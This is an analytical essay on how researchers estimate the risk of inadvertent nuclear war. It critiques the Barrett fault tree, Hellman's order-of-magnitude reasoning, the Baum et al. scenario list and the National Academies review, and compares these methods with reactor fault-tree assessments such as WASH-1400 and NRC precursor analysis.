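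| Measure | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| One country moves its submarines | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Both countries move their submarines | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| One country at lowered alert half the time | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Both countries at lowered alert half the time | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The submarine result makes sense because decision time enters the tree at only one place, the unresolved display conferences in a crisis. If both countries move their submarines, every alarm has the longer decision time of a land-based attack, and the unresolved share falls from about 35 percent to less than 1 percent at the best-guess values. This removes most of the alarms in the crisis branch without any improvement in the sensors, but it does not affect the low-tension branch.

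The figures for lowered alert are much less informative. Barrett and colleagues assume that a false alarm during a period of lowered alert cannot lead to a launch, so the risk must fall by half if both countries spend half their time on lowered alert, and by a quarter if only one does. These reductions follow from the assumption and are not separate evidence that the policy would work.

Both measures could raise other risks. A country that believed its rival's submarines were far away would be more exposed to a surprise attack from nearby. A side that learned to detect when the other had lowered its alert would know when to strike. Barrett and colleagues say in their plain-language summary that they would want an analysis of such effects, including the effect on deliberate war, before recommending either measure.

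### Why the alarm counts hardly matter at low tension

The false alarm counts are the most solid data in the model, but they have little influence on the result in the low-tension branch because of the zero-failure formula.

Suppose that there are r threat assessment conferences per year, and that in 37 years (1975 to 2012) officers never promoted one. There have been 37r trials without a promotion, so the mean promotion probability is 1/(37r + 2). The expected number of promoted alarms per year is the alarm rate multiplied by this probability:

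r / (37r + 2).

The estimate is 0.0263 at two alarms per year and 0.0256 at one. Halving the number of alarms lowers the estimate by less than 3 percent because fewer alarms also provide less evidence that promotions are rare. Even at one alarm every ten years the estimate is 0.0175, and at twenty alarms per year it is 0.0270.

This expression is a reconstruction, since Barrett and colleagues do not print it, but it agrees with what they publish. In the diagrams of the computer model in the *Appendix and Supplement*, the promotion probability depends on the number of alarms since 1975, which the computer draws at random from a Poisson distribution with the chosen yearly rate. Averaging over those draws changes the two values slightly, to 0.0267 and 0.0263, which are even closer together. Barrett and colleagues also noticed that when they scaled the alarm rates down, the probability of war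 fell by a smaller factor. They explain that a lower alarm rate in their model produces a higher promotion probability, which offsets the reduction.

As r grows, the expression approaches 1/37, or 0.027. An analyst who had never seen the alarm counts, but knew there had been no promotions in 37 years and treated every yearly rate of promotions as equally likely beforehand, would also get a mean rate of exactly 1/37. Multiplying by the launch probability of one third gives 0.009 launches per year. This estimate no longer depends on the sensors, the conferences or the alarm counts, only on the length of the record, a prior, and the single Norwegian rocket incident.

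Preventing future false alarms is still useful. The sensitivity test by Barrett and colleagues changes the alarm rate for the entire period since 1975, so it estimates how much the result would change if the true rate had been lower all along, not the effect of reducing the rate from now on. After 74 alarms without a promotion, halving the rate from two alarms a year to one would leave those 74 trials in the record and halve the expected number of promoted alarms a year, from 0.0263 to 0.0132.

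One result seems to contradict the reconstruction. Barrett and colleagues ranked their inputs by how strongly each one correlates with the output across the 10,000 runs. The yearly number of threat assessment conferences was among the important ones, along with the decision times, the split between land-based and submarine missiles, and the launch probabilities. But the model uses only two values for the number of conferences, zero and two. As far as the diagrams show, a run that draws zero applies it to the whole period, which removes ordinary alarms from the low-tension branch. Changing the number from zero to two therefore has a large effect on the output, even though changing it from one to two has hardly any.

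This way of drawing the rate also lowers the estimate. The record shows six conferences in seven years, an average of 0.86 per year, which would give about 0.026 promoted alarms per year. Using a rate of two conferences per year in three of every seven runs and zero in the rest gives an average of only 0.011. This method treats the quiet years as a 57 percent chance that serious alarms never happen in calm times, although they do happen.

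### The same effect in a crisis

The offset is weaker in the crisis branch because there are far fewer trials. With average inputs, the model has about one crisis every 37 years. Each crisis lasts 21.5 days and produces about three unresolved display conferences in each country, six in total. Six trials without a promotion give a mean promotion probability of one eighth. The rate of promoted alarms is then (1/37) × (6/8) = 0.020 per year. Multiplying that by the launch probability of one half gives 0.010, in line with the published mean for Safe Calm. Halving the number of display conferences lowers the result by a fifth. This fits the sensitivity test, in which Barrett and colleagues found the offset less pronounced for Safe Calm than for the base case.

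The six trials, however, are imaginary. The count behind the most likely crisis frequency includes only one crisis, in 1962, thirteen years before the period begins, so officers had no crisis alarms to promote or decline. The model calculates how many alarms to expect during crises since 1975 and treats them all as alarms that officers declined to promote. With no trials, the same formula would put the promotion probability at one half, four times as high. The probability of war would also rise, but by less, because several alarms in one crisis can start only one war.

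### One rocket, counted once

Barrett and colleagues also treat the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident inconsistently. In the launch node, they count it as an attack conference, which gives them their one trial of what leaders do. An alarm can reach an attack conference only if somebody promotes it, yet in the promotion node they use the formula for events that have never happened.

The published calculation counts the leaders' decision not to launch in 1995, which lowers the estimate, but omits the fact that the alarm reached them, which would raise it. Either consistent treatment of the incident would give a higher figure. If it counts in both places, there has been one promotion in n alarms, so the mean promotion probability becomes 2/(n + 2) and the contribution of ordinary alarms to the low-tension branch doubles. If it counts in neither, the promotion probability is unchanged, but the launch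 probability returns from one third to one half and the contribution rises by 50 percent.

The launch node applies the Russian rocket case to both countries, and the model elsewhere treats the two warning systems as interchangeable. If the case is evidence about American presidents, it should presumably also be evidence about the officers who brief them. This makes it hard to defend the promotion node as describing the United States alone, even though the alarm counts are American and no American alarm is known to have led to an attack conference.

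It is uncertain how well the 1995 incident fits either node. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, which Barrett and colleagues cite for the incident, say that official details have never come out. They think it most probable that the rocket set off automated alarms at the radar sites, which then notified commanders in Moscow and elsewhere. The radars could establish only that the object had the height and speed of an American Trident missile. If the Russian leaders never seriously considered launching, the incident is little evidence of how they would respond to an alarm they believed.

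### Thirty-seven years without a war

Barrett and colleagues test their results against the fact that no inadvertent war occurred between 1975 and 2012. If the probability of an event is the same every year and n years have passed without it, the upper limit on that probability, at a confidence level of 1 − α, is

u = 1 − α^(1/n).

With n = 37 and α = 0.05, u is 0.08. A model with a best estimate above 0.08 per year would fail at the 95 percent level, since two countries running that risk would have had less than a 5 percent chance of avoiding a mistaken launch throughout the period. The model passes because its means, 0.02 and 0.01, are below 0.08.

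This is a weak test. At a rate of 0.02 per year, the chance of 37 years without war is 47 percent, and at 0.0002 it is 99 percent. Even at 0.07, the top of the 90 percent interval, the chance is about 7 percent, so the test does not rule that rate out. Barrett and colleagues admit that many readers will find a limit of 8 percent per year too high to be very useful, and they suggest that checking the individual inputs would be more productive.

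The model could also hardly have failed this test, because its promotion probabilities are already based on the absence of promotions over the same 37 years. By the reconstruction above, ordinary alarms can contribute at most (1/37) × (1/3) per year at low tension and (1/37) × (1/2) in a crisis, a total of 0.023 whatever the alarm rates are. Terrorism adds little. The model would therefore pass with almost any alarm data, so passing does not show that the data were right.

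As a further check, the 2013 paper compares its base-case median of 0.009 with Hellman's estimate of roughly 1 percent per year. It points out that Hellman's figure covers nuclear war from every cause, whereas its own covers only false alarms, so the match is less close than it looks. The estimates are also not fully independent, since both use Hellman's frequency of crises.

### What the model leaves uncertain

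Barrett and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits. Their alarm counts were thirty years old when they published, and NORAD had released no such figures since the mid-1980s, so the absence of reported alarms since then proves little. The crisis frequency is probably too high for the period after the Cold War, because it draws mainly on four decades of Soviet-American confrontation. They say the result in Safe Calm is roughly proportional to that frequency. They treat almost all the inputs as independent, so the model can't account for a crisis making alarms more frequent or slower to resolve.

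They think the launch node shows the method's shortcomings most plainly. The model leaves out most of the large literature on how leaders and organisations make nuclear decisions. Under the uniform prior, a president who launches on nine false alarms out of ten is as plausible as one who launches on one out of ten. If the launch probability were one in a hundred in both branches, the mean for the base case would fall from 0.02 to about 0.0005. Someone who finds that figure more realistic can still accept the rest of the tree.

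Uniform priors probably make the estimates for several branches too high, but omitted causes make the total too low. Barrett and colleagues mention two incidents that their tree would not have covered. In 2007 the US Air Force unintentionally flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country, and in October 2010 controllers lost contact with 50 land-based missiles for 45 minutes. Neither was a false warning of attack, but both suggest that nuclear forces can still go wrong in ways that surprise the people in charge of them. Barrett and colleagues therefore advise readers to give more weight to ranges and overall trends than to particular output values.

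Government officials could fill some of the gaps more easily, because they could look up how many alarms there have been since 1983 and how long each took to resolve. In a later paper for RAND, Barrett wrote that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

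## Estimates that start from crises, and the National Academies' verdict on them

The 2013 fault tree starts from false alarms and treats a crisis as a condition that makes them more dangerous. But a crisis can also lead to nuclear war without a false alarm, for example if a commander under attack decides to use a nuclear weapon. Martin Hellman, the engineer whose work on crisis frequency informed the 2013 model, started from crises instead.

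### Hellman's chain from Cuba to full-scale war

Hellman published the calculation in 2008 and later explained it to students in a course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012). It covers only crises over Cuba. For one to end in full-scale war, an event must occur that could start a crisis, the event must actually start one, somebody must use a nuclear weapon, and the fighting must then escalate. In symbols,

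λ = λ₀ · P₁ · P₂ · P₃,

where λ₀ is the yearly rate of initiating events and each P is the probability of the next step, given the steps before it.

Hellman counted three initiating events between 1960 and 2010. The United States began placing missiles in Turkey in 1961, which helped bring about the Cuban missile crisis. In the 1980s President Reagan threatened a new blockade of Cuba, which would have broken one of the terms that ended that crisis. Later, American plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe angered Russia. Three events in fifty years give a rate of 0.06 per year, and one of the three became a crisis, so P₁ is one third.

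There is no record from which to estimate the last two steps. For the first use of a nuclear weapon, Hellman turned to the opinions of people who had been in the room in 1962. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put them at about one in a hundred, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounted the two low opinions because of dangers that the Americans had missed. Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. He settled on a range of 0.1 to 0.5, and used the same range for escalation to full-scale war. The product is

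0.06 × ⅓ × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.0002 to 0.005 per year,

or between one war in 5,000 years and one in 200. Hellman compared this to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, each with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure per year.

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, object that three events are a small sample and that history could easily have produced one or five. The sample is small, but the number of initiating events doesn't change the answer. Three events in fifty years, of which one became a crisis, give 3/50 × 1/3 = 1/50. Five events would give 5/50 × 1/5, which is also 1/50. The product of the first two factors depends only on there having been one Cuban crisis in fifty years. Hellman later merged them into a single rate of major crises, arguing that fewer parameters leave less room for error and unconscious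 bias.

### From the Cuban pathway to 1 percent a year

The product is a lower bound on the risk of nuclear war because it leaves out every crisis that does not involve Cuba. Hellman's better-known figure of 1 percent a year covers all causes. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), he reaches it by ruling out values that seem too high or too low until one power of ten is left, rather than by adding more pathways.

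Hellman considers a risk of 10 percent a year too high because the world would then have had less than one chance in 500 of getting through sixty years without a nuclear war. He considers 0.1 percent too low because current policies could then continue for about a thousand years before a war became likely. His later book chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, adds that one major crisis in 66 years implies about fifteen in a thousand years, at least one of which would probably end in nuclear war. That leaves 1 percent, meaning anywhere from about 0.3 to 3 percent. Hellman has informally asked roughly 1,000 people about both limits, and the vast majority agreed with them.

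The upper limit is based on the historical record, but the lower limit is based on a judgement about how dangerous crises are. A risk of 0.1 percent a year means about one war in a thousand years. If there are fifteen crises in that time, each has about a 7 percent chance of causing a war. Anyone who uses this argument to reject 0.1 percent as too low must therefore believe that a crisis like that of 1962 has a higher chance than that. Kennedy's estimate for the 1962 crisis was above 7 percent, but Bundy's was not.

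The central figure is harder to justify by major crises alone. If they come once in 66 years and are the only source of war, two out of three would have to end in war to produce a risk of 1 percent a year, which is more than Kennedy's highest estimate. A risk of 3 percent a year would be impossible. Much of the risk would have to come from lesser crises, false alarms and other causes. Hellman allows for this, since he says only that the worst month of 1962 probably contained more than 10 percent of all the risk since 1955. But he leaves the lesser crises to future analysis, so the largest part of the 1 percent may have the least analysis behind it.

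The figure is also a long-run average. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compares the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With one bullet in six chambers, those risks are about 1 percent and 17 percent a year.

### What a near miss is worth

Hellman defends such estimates by arguing that accidents that stop halfway still provide evidence. His example is the Concorde, which had no fatal crashes before July 2000. But its tyres had failed at ten to a hundred times the rate of those on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. In the crash, a burst tyre ruptured a tank and the leaking fuel caught fire. An analyst could have seen in advance that burst tyres and punctured tanks were common, and could have used leaks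 on other aircraft to estimate the chance of a fire.

Nuclear crises provide much poorer evidence of this kind. In 1999 a British general in Kosovo refused an order from his American superior because he feared it would lead to combat with Russian troops. Hellman suggests, as a rough first estimate, a 50 percent chance that the British general would have agreed with his superior, since one of the two generals thought the risk worth taking. But the American is in the sample only because he gave the order, and the one officer who had to decide whether to obey it refused.

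Hellman also suggests a chance of about 25 percent that a Soviet submarine would have fired its nuclear torpedo in 1962, if reports that the captain wanted to use it are correct. Baum and colleagues cite the submarine's communications officer, who later said that the crew never came close to firing the torpedo intentionally. The two accounts would lead to very different probabilities.

### Fourteen scenarios and sixty incidents

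Baum and colleagues set out to cover every important route to nuclear war between any states. Their model has two branches. On one, a state knows that it is not under nuclear attack but strikes first because of some other threat. On the other, it wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has already happened and strikes back. The yearly rate of nuclear war is

λ = λ_T · P_T + λ_F · P_F,

where λ_T is the rate of threats that could provoke a deliberate first strike, λ_F is the rate of false beliefs, and each P is the probability that a state responds with nuclear weapons. The branches divide into 14 scenarios, and the paper sorts 60 historical incidents among them.

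| Branch | Scenario | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate first strike | Direct conventional war, intentional escalation | 11 |
| | Proxy war, intentional escalation | 9 |
| | Crisis, intentional escalation | 9 |
| | Direct conventional war, inadvertent escalation | 2 |
| | Proxy war, inadvertent escalation | 0 |
| | Crisis, inadvertent escalation | 3 |
| False belief of attack | Unauthorised detonation | 4 |
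| | Detonation of a weapon built by a non-state group | 4 |
| | Accidental detonation at home | 3 |
| | Accidental detonation abroad | 0 |
| | False alarm from a military exercise | 3 |
| | False alarm from a non-military event | 7 |
| | False alarm from human error | 3 |
| | False alarm from a technical fault | 2 |

False alarms, the main subject of the 2013 tree, make up only a quarter of the list, but their share of the risk may be different. Baum and colleagues searched some scenarios more thoroughly than others, and they expect that they found more of the American incidents because the United States is relatively open about them.

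The incidents also differ enormously in seriousness, but the dataset does not grade them. One entry is the bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and dropped two nuclear bombs, one of which landed with five of its six safety devices out of action. Another is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's purchase of an Australian ranch where it hoped to mine uranium. Baum and colleagues leave the grading to future research because historians disagree about how serious the incidents were. They contrast a study by Patricia Lewis and colleagues, which argues that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, with one by Bruno Tertrais, which argues that none has come close since 1945.

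Their own theory helps explain the disagreement. In it, a state uses nuclear weapons when its inclination to do so rises above a threshold, which depends on things such as its leaders' attitudes and the strength of the norm against nuclear use. Nobody can directly observe the inclination or the threshold, so nobody can measure how close the two came in a particular incident.

For this reason the paper gives no total. Baum and colleagues say that an estimate at this stage would require considerable guesswork and would probably be quite mistaken, though they think further research could produce one. They also reject estimating the rate by dividing one nuclear war, the Second World War, by 72 years of nuclear weapons. The United States was the only nuclear power in 1945 and had no retaliation to fear, so that war is weak evidence about the present rate.

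Even with every incident graded, an analyst could not treat the 60 incidents as independent. Six of them occurred during or within days of the Cuban missile crisis. Baum and colleagues point out that high tension raises all four terms of their equation at once. Multiplying the terms' long-run averages therefore understates the risk. Suppose a state spends 1 percent of its time in crisis. False beliefs of attack arise at a rate of 1 per year in a crisis and 0.01 per year in calm, and the state responds to them with probability 0.5 in a crisis and 0.01 in calm. Averaged over time, the rate is about 0.02 and the probability about 0.015, which multiply to 0.0003 wars per year. Calculating crisis and calm separately and adding the results gives 0.0051, which is 17 times higher.

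### Three trees without numbers

In the 2016 report for RAND, Barrett gives no probabilities either, but covers three pathways in more detail and draws each as a simple fault tree. The tree for early-warning false alarms keeps the 2013 model's crisis and low-tension branches but drops its separate branch for terrorism.

The escalation tree starts with a conventional war between American and Russian forces near Russia's borders. An AND gate joins this war to two further events: an American action that provokes Russia into using a small battlefield nuclear weapon, and a later Russian launch of long-range weapons. The provocation can be an attack whose significance American commanders misjudge, such as a strike on Russian command posts, or a mistake, such as bombing the wrong target. This pathway does not require Russia to believe it is under nuclear attack, so it falls outside inadvertent war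 as defined here.

The remaining tree concerns Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a Soviet system meant to allow retaliation after an attack had killed the leadership. Western analysts disagree about how much of it the Soviet Union deployed. As Barrett describes it, Russia would switch the system on in a crisis, and an officer in a bunker could then launch if the system detected a nuclear explosion and lost contact with the leaders. An AND gate joins these two conditions, but they are open to common-cause failure because one terrorist bomb near Moscow could produce both, as it does in Barrett's illustrative scenario.

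These trees give decision makers a list of places to intervene, which can be useful even without an estimate of the total probability. In November 2015, for example, Russia had one working early-warning satellite in a highly elliptical orbit and none in a geostationary orbit, which made it harder for its officers to confirm that no attack was coming. Barrett suggests that the United States consider letting Russia put launch sensors at or near American missile silos, or reopening talks on a joint warning centre.

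The trees are less useful when a measure lowers one risk and raises another. If Russian leaders trusted Dead Hand to retaliate, they might feel less pressure to launch on a warning that could be false. Keeping the system active would then reduce the risk in the false-alarm tree and increase it in the Dead Hand tree. Barrett discusses both effects, but without probabilities nobody can tell which is larger.

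### The National Academies on total and comparative risk

In 2019, Congress used the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 to request an outside review of the whole field. The National Academies published the first part in 2023. Their committee assessed methods and did not attempt its own estimate.

It identified seven classes of scenario that might lead to nuclear war: preventive, preemptive, escalatory, catalytic (a third party draws nuclear states into war), accidental, unauthorised and misinformed. The classes overlap and may not be complete, and an analyst who leaves one out will underestimate the total risk. Inadvertent war, as the 2013 model defines it, falls mainly in the misinformed class, so the model covers only a small part of the range of scenarios.

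The committee found little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war, and noted that expert opinion is often the only basis for an estimate. It also found that the scenarios depend on many connected factors, including what each side believes about the other. Given this uncertainty and leaders' different attitudes to risk, it concluded that "the policy relevance of an overall risk analysis is unclear".

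The National Academies had more confidence in narrower questions that analysts can test, such as whether the communications that control nuclear forces work as intended, or how often a detector at a border crossing misses radioactive material. They also concluded that comparing options may be more useful to decision makers than estimating absolute risks, and easier to explain. They described Hellman's order-of-magnitude method as not yet widely tested but worth further investigation. They cited the 2013 fault tree as an example of how such methods can support qualitative analysis, although the tree had been used to calculate probabilities.

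Comparisons are more robust because some errors cancel. If a measure halves the rate of false alarms from now on and every path to war includes a false alarm, it halves the risk, whatever the chance that leaders would launch. But errors cancel only in factors that all the paths share. In the 2013 model, the benefit of moving submarines farther away depended on whether leaders might launch in calm times. The committee noted that a calculation of relative risk generally has to start from an absolute one.

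A second part of the study examined the methods the government uses, and the National Academies released a public version in 2024. The committee found many analyses of specific questions but few of the overall risk. One exception was a new qualitative tool at Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces. Its analysts update their assessment of each nuclear-armed adversary daily, and the commander sends a weekly summary to the defence secretary. The tool covers the failure of deterrence but not inadvertent or accidental launch, so it does not address the risk that the 2013 fault tree was designed to estimate.

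### Why an order of magnitude might still be enough

Hellman responds to doubts about an overall estimate by arguing that the plausible answers differ so widely that even a crude one could settle the main question. A risk of one in 100 million per year, roughly that of an extinction-level asteroid, would be acceptable. At 1 percent a year, a child born today would be more likely than not to see a nuclear war in an expected lifetime of about 85 years. Even 0.1 percent a year, which he considers too low, adds up to almost 10 percent over a century.

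Hellman also argues that the choice between policies depends on the level of existing risk, because a change that would be dangerous if that risk were tiny might be highly desirable if it were 1 percent a year. Suppose that a reform halves the existing risk but adds a new risk of 0.1 percent a year. If the existing risk is 1 percent, the reform lowers the total to 0.6 percent. If the existing risk is 0.01 percent, the reform raises the total about tenfold. A purely comparative analysis would not show this, and many of the measures Barrett discusses involve the same kind of trade-off.

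This is a good reason to want the number, but it does not make the number more reliable. With Bundy's odds of one in a hundred and one major crisis every 66 years, the risk from such crises is about 0.015 percent a year, well below Hellman's lower limit. That would still be equivalent to living among 150 nuclear power plants, and it is slightly above the 0.01 percent a year that Hellman suspects is the most that most people would accept. There may therefore be a good case for reducing the risk even if the estimate is far off, but a large error could change whether a reform with risks of its own is worth choosing.

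## How fault trees performed for nuclear reactors, and the pruned-tree experiment

There has been no inadvertent nuclear war to check the launch models against, but a much larger model built in the same way has been checked against reactor accidents. Reactor engineers also had much better data on the causes of accidents, so a weakness in the reactor model is likely to be worse in a model of war.

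### One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts about an accident in which a reactor lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Commission's estimate, based mostly on opinion, was around one in a million per reactor per year. It admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

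The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, replaced the poll with a calculation. About 60 people, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, spent three years and about $4 million on it. By then, American reactors of the types the study covered had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel.

The team drew event trees for accidents that began with a fault such as a broken cooling pipe or a loss of outside power. They estimated how likely the safety systems were to fail by using fault trees based on records of component failures, operator errors and maintenance errors. They analyzed thousands of accident paths this way. The team then combined the possible releases of radioactivity with weather and population data to estimate deaths and damage.

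The team estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. For 100 reactors, that is one core melt in 200 years. In the executive summary, they put the chance of a reactor accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year, the same as for a meteorite. They conceded that they could not prove they had considered every accident sequence, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the risk.

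### What the Lewis review kept and rejected

Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary, so the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed the method and recommended using it more widely. The method had already helped identify a valve problem as the largest contributor to core-melt risk in one of the two reactors studied, and engineers had since addressed the problem in the plants that had it.

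They were certain that the core-melt estimate was more uncertain than the study's factor of five, though they could not tell whether it was too high or too low. The data were often thin, and the team had extended detailed analyses of two reactors to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for differences between the reactors. Many of the 98 lacked an automatic pump trip that had cut the calculated probability of one kind of core melt tenfold.

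The treatment of common-cause failure drew the harshest criticism. To estimate the probability that three adjacent control rods would all fail to enter the core, the team started from a probability of 10⁻⁴ for a single rod. If the rods fail independently, the answer is (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹². If one rod's failure means that all three fail 1 percent of the time, the answer is 10⁻⁶. The team took the geometric mean,

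√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

The ordinary average of the same two values is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 times higher. There was no engineering reason to prefer either average, and Lewis and colleagues thought the lower bound was too low to be meaningful. They preferred to report credible bounds when the data could not support a single number.

They defended using expert judgement for individual steps. Their example was racehorse odds, which agree well with results over many races because the people setting them have long experience. They advised extra caution for steps that nobody had experience with, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. The president's decision in the launch models is also a step that nobody has experience with.

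In January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable, according to the policy statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). The commission still supported wider use of the method. Staff could use it to compare accident sequences or designs, but not to calculate a subsystem's absolute failure probability without adequate data.

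### The fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, seven months before the study's final version came out, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent, partly because their cables ran too close together. Operators improvised a water supply and eventually shut the reactor down safely. The study's main results did not include fire among the important causes of accidents.

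In an appendix, the study's team calculated that the fire had a 1 in 300 chance of melting the core. Lewis and colleagues declined to endorse that or any other figure, because they doubted that chance had played much part in the outcome. For example, four relief valves failed after five and a half hours because repeated use had emptied their compressed-air tank. The team instead treated this time as the average of an exponential distribution, which implies a 63 percent chance that the valves would have failed sooner. The same method would give a car that went 250 miles on one tank of petrol about a 14 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next.

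The objection applies to near misses in general. A meteorite that lands a hundred yards from someone is a near miss because nothing steered it away, but the hundreds of cars that pass within a few feet of a driver every day are not near misses, because their drivers are steering. An analyst can't say how close an accident came to disaster without knowing which parts of it could easily have gone differently. The false-alarm models have this problem too, because they also use an exponential distribution, in their case for the time officers take to dismiss an alarm.

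### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater and shut down. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

Assuming a round figure of 500 reactor-years of American operation by then, the study's central estimate implied a 2.5 percent chance of at least one core melt. The upper end of its range, one in 4,000 per reactor-year, implied a 12 percent chance. The accident was therefore unlikely under the central estimate, but not unlikely enough to refute the study.

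The type of accident was much less surprising. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, human errors and transients (disturbances that require a shutdown) contributed heavily to the risk, and Three Mile Island combined all three. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding.

They had been less perceptive about operators. After Browns Ferry, they thought the study had probably underrated operators' ability to rescue a failing reactor. They also warned that operators could make an accident much worse in ways that are hard to analyse, as the operators at Three Mile Island did.

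### Predicted and observed core melts

By the mid-2020s the world's power reactors had run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The study's central estimate implies one core melt over that much operation, but there had been three accidents involving five reactors: one reactor at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

| Way of counting | Core melts | Approximate reactor-years | Observed rate |
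|---|---|---|---|
| World, by accident | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| World, by reactor | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| United States only | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

The observed rates are three to five times the central estimate, near the upper end of the study's range. If the central estimate were correct, the chance of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be 8 percent. Counting the three core melts at Fukushima separately would bring the total to five and reduce this chance to 0.4 percent, but a single tsunami caused all three, so the 8 percent is fairer. Including older reactors in which only some of the fuel melted, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would raise the observed rate.

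Suvrat Raju's *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016) used Bayesian statistics to compare the nuclear industry's probabilistic assessments with the accident record. Raju concluded that the record rules out the predicted frequencies with very high confidence, even allowing for any reasonable variation in safety standards over time and between regions.

Defenders of the method reply that the world's reactors differ too much to be counted together. The 1975 study covered American water-cooled reactors, whereas Chernobyl had a different design and no comparable containment building, and Fukushima's sea defences were too low for its site. Reactors have also improved. Rasmussen's team warned against applying their estimate to the reactors of 2000, which they expected to be safer. The NRC later updated the study with separate assessments of five plants.

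These are good reasons not to apply a world average to a particular reactor, but they don't show that the lower predictions are right. Even with no core melts in the roughly 4,500 American reactor-years since 1979, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about one per 1,500 reactor-years. People can also easily explain after each accident why that plant was exceptional, and they may be able to do the same after the next one.

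Some early defenders thought the study was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* concluded that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high, but agreed that its error bars were much too narrow. The later record suggests that the study was too optimistic.

Even so, an error of a factor of three to five is respectable for a forecast of something that had never happened in the reactors it covered. The engineers had measured failure rates for many components and knew the system's design. The launch models have neither kind of information for their most important steps.

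### Putting a real accident into the model

Lewis and colleagues recommended analysing accident precursors as they appeared, and an official inquiry into Three Mile Island called for a systematic review of operating experience. An obvious precursor to Three Mile Island occurred in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there, like those at Three Mile Island, cut back the emergency cooling before they found the fault, but the reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage.

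The NRC responded with the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which still publishes annual results. The NRC released the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the procedure. Reviewers read one or two hundred reports from plants each year and screen out about 85 percent of them. For the rest, analysts establish what failed and when, and check whether other equipment was out of service at the same time. If a simple calculation cannot rule out an event, they enter it into a computer model of that plant.

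The analyst assigns a failure probability of 1 to everything that failed during the event. Equipment that worked, or that wasn't needed, keeps its ordinary probability of failing. The model then adds up the probabilities of the sequences that would have ended in core damage, allowing for repairs and improvised measures. The result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance of core damage given the event. An event normally counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

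On 6 February 1996, a transformer shorted out during a storm at the Catawba 2 reactor in South Carolina, and the plant lost its outside power. Both emergency diesel generators started, but a breaker failed to connect one of them to its circuit, and operators took 2 hours and 25 minutes to close it. In the heading of its entry, the NRC attributes the loss of that generator to maintenance instead. For such an event, the analyst sets the probabilities of the loss of outside power and the breaker failure to 1 and estimates how likely the other generator was to fail too. If we use invented probabilities of 0.05 for that failure and 0.04 for the operators then failing to restore power in time, the product is 0.002, which happens to match the NRC's published result of 2 × 10⁻³.

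Some faults cause no accident at the time but leave a plant less protected. For these, the analyst calculates the added risk over the period of exposure:

ΔP = (f₁ − f₀) · t,

where f₁ is the yearly core-damage rate with the fault, f₀ is the rate without it, and t is the duration in years. In 2024 the NRC listed a diesel generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania that had been out of order for 96 days, and placed the added risk between one in a million and one in 100,000. Dividing by 96/365 of a year shows that the fault had raised the yearly rate by between 4 and 38 in a million.

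The most recent significant precursor in the NRC's 2024 list is from 2002, when Davis-Besse had a corroded reactor vessel lid and other faults. The NRC estimated that these added 6 × 10⁻³ to the probability of core damage. More than twenty years without another is better evidence of improvement than the absence of core melts, because precursors are much more common.

Precursor analysis therefore extracts information from accidents that stopped partway, but only with a model that can calculate the probability of the remaining steps. In the 2013 launch tree, the false alarm of November 1979 would have about a 0.4 percent chance of ending in a launch (a 1/76 chance of being escalated to the president times a 1/3 chance of launch after that), but both factors depend heavily on the priors.

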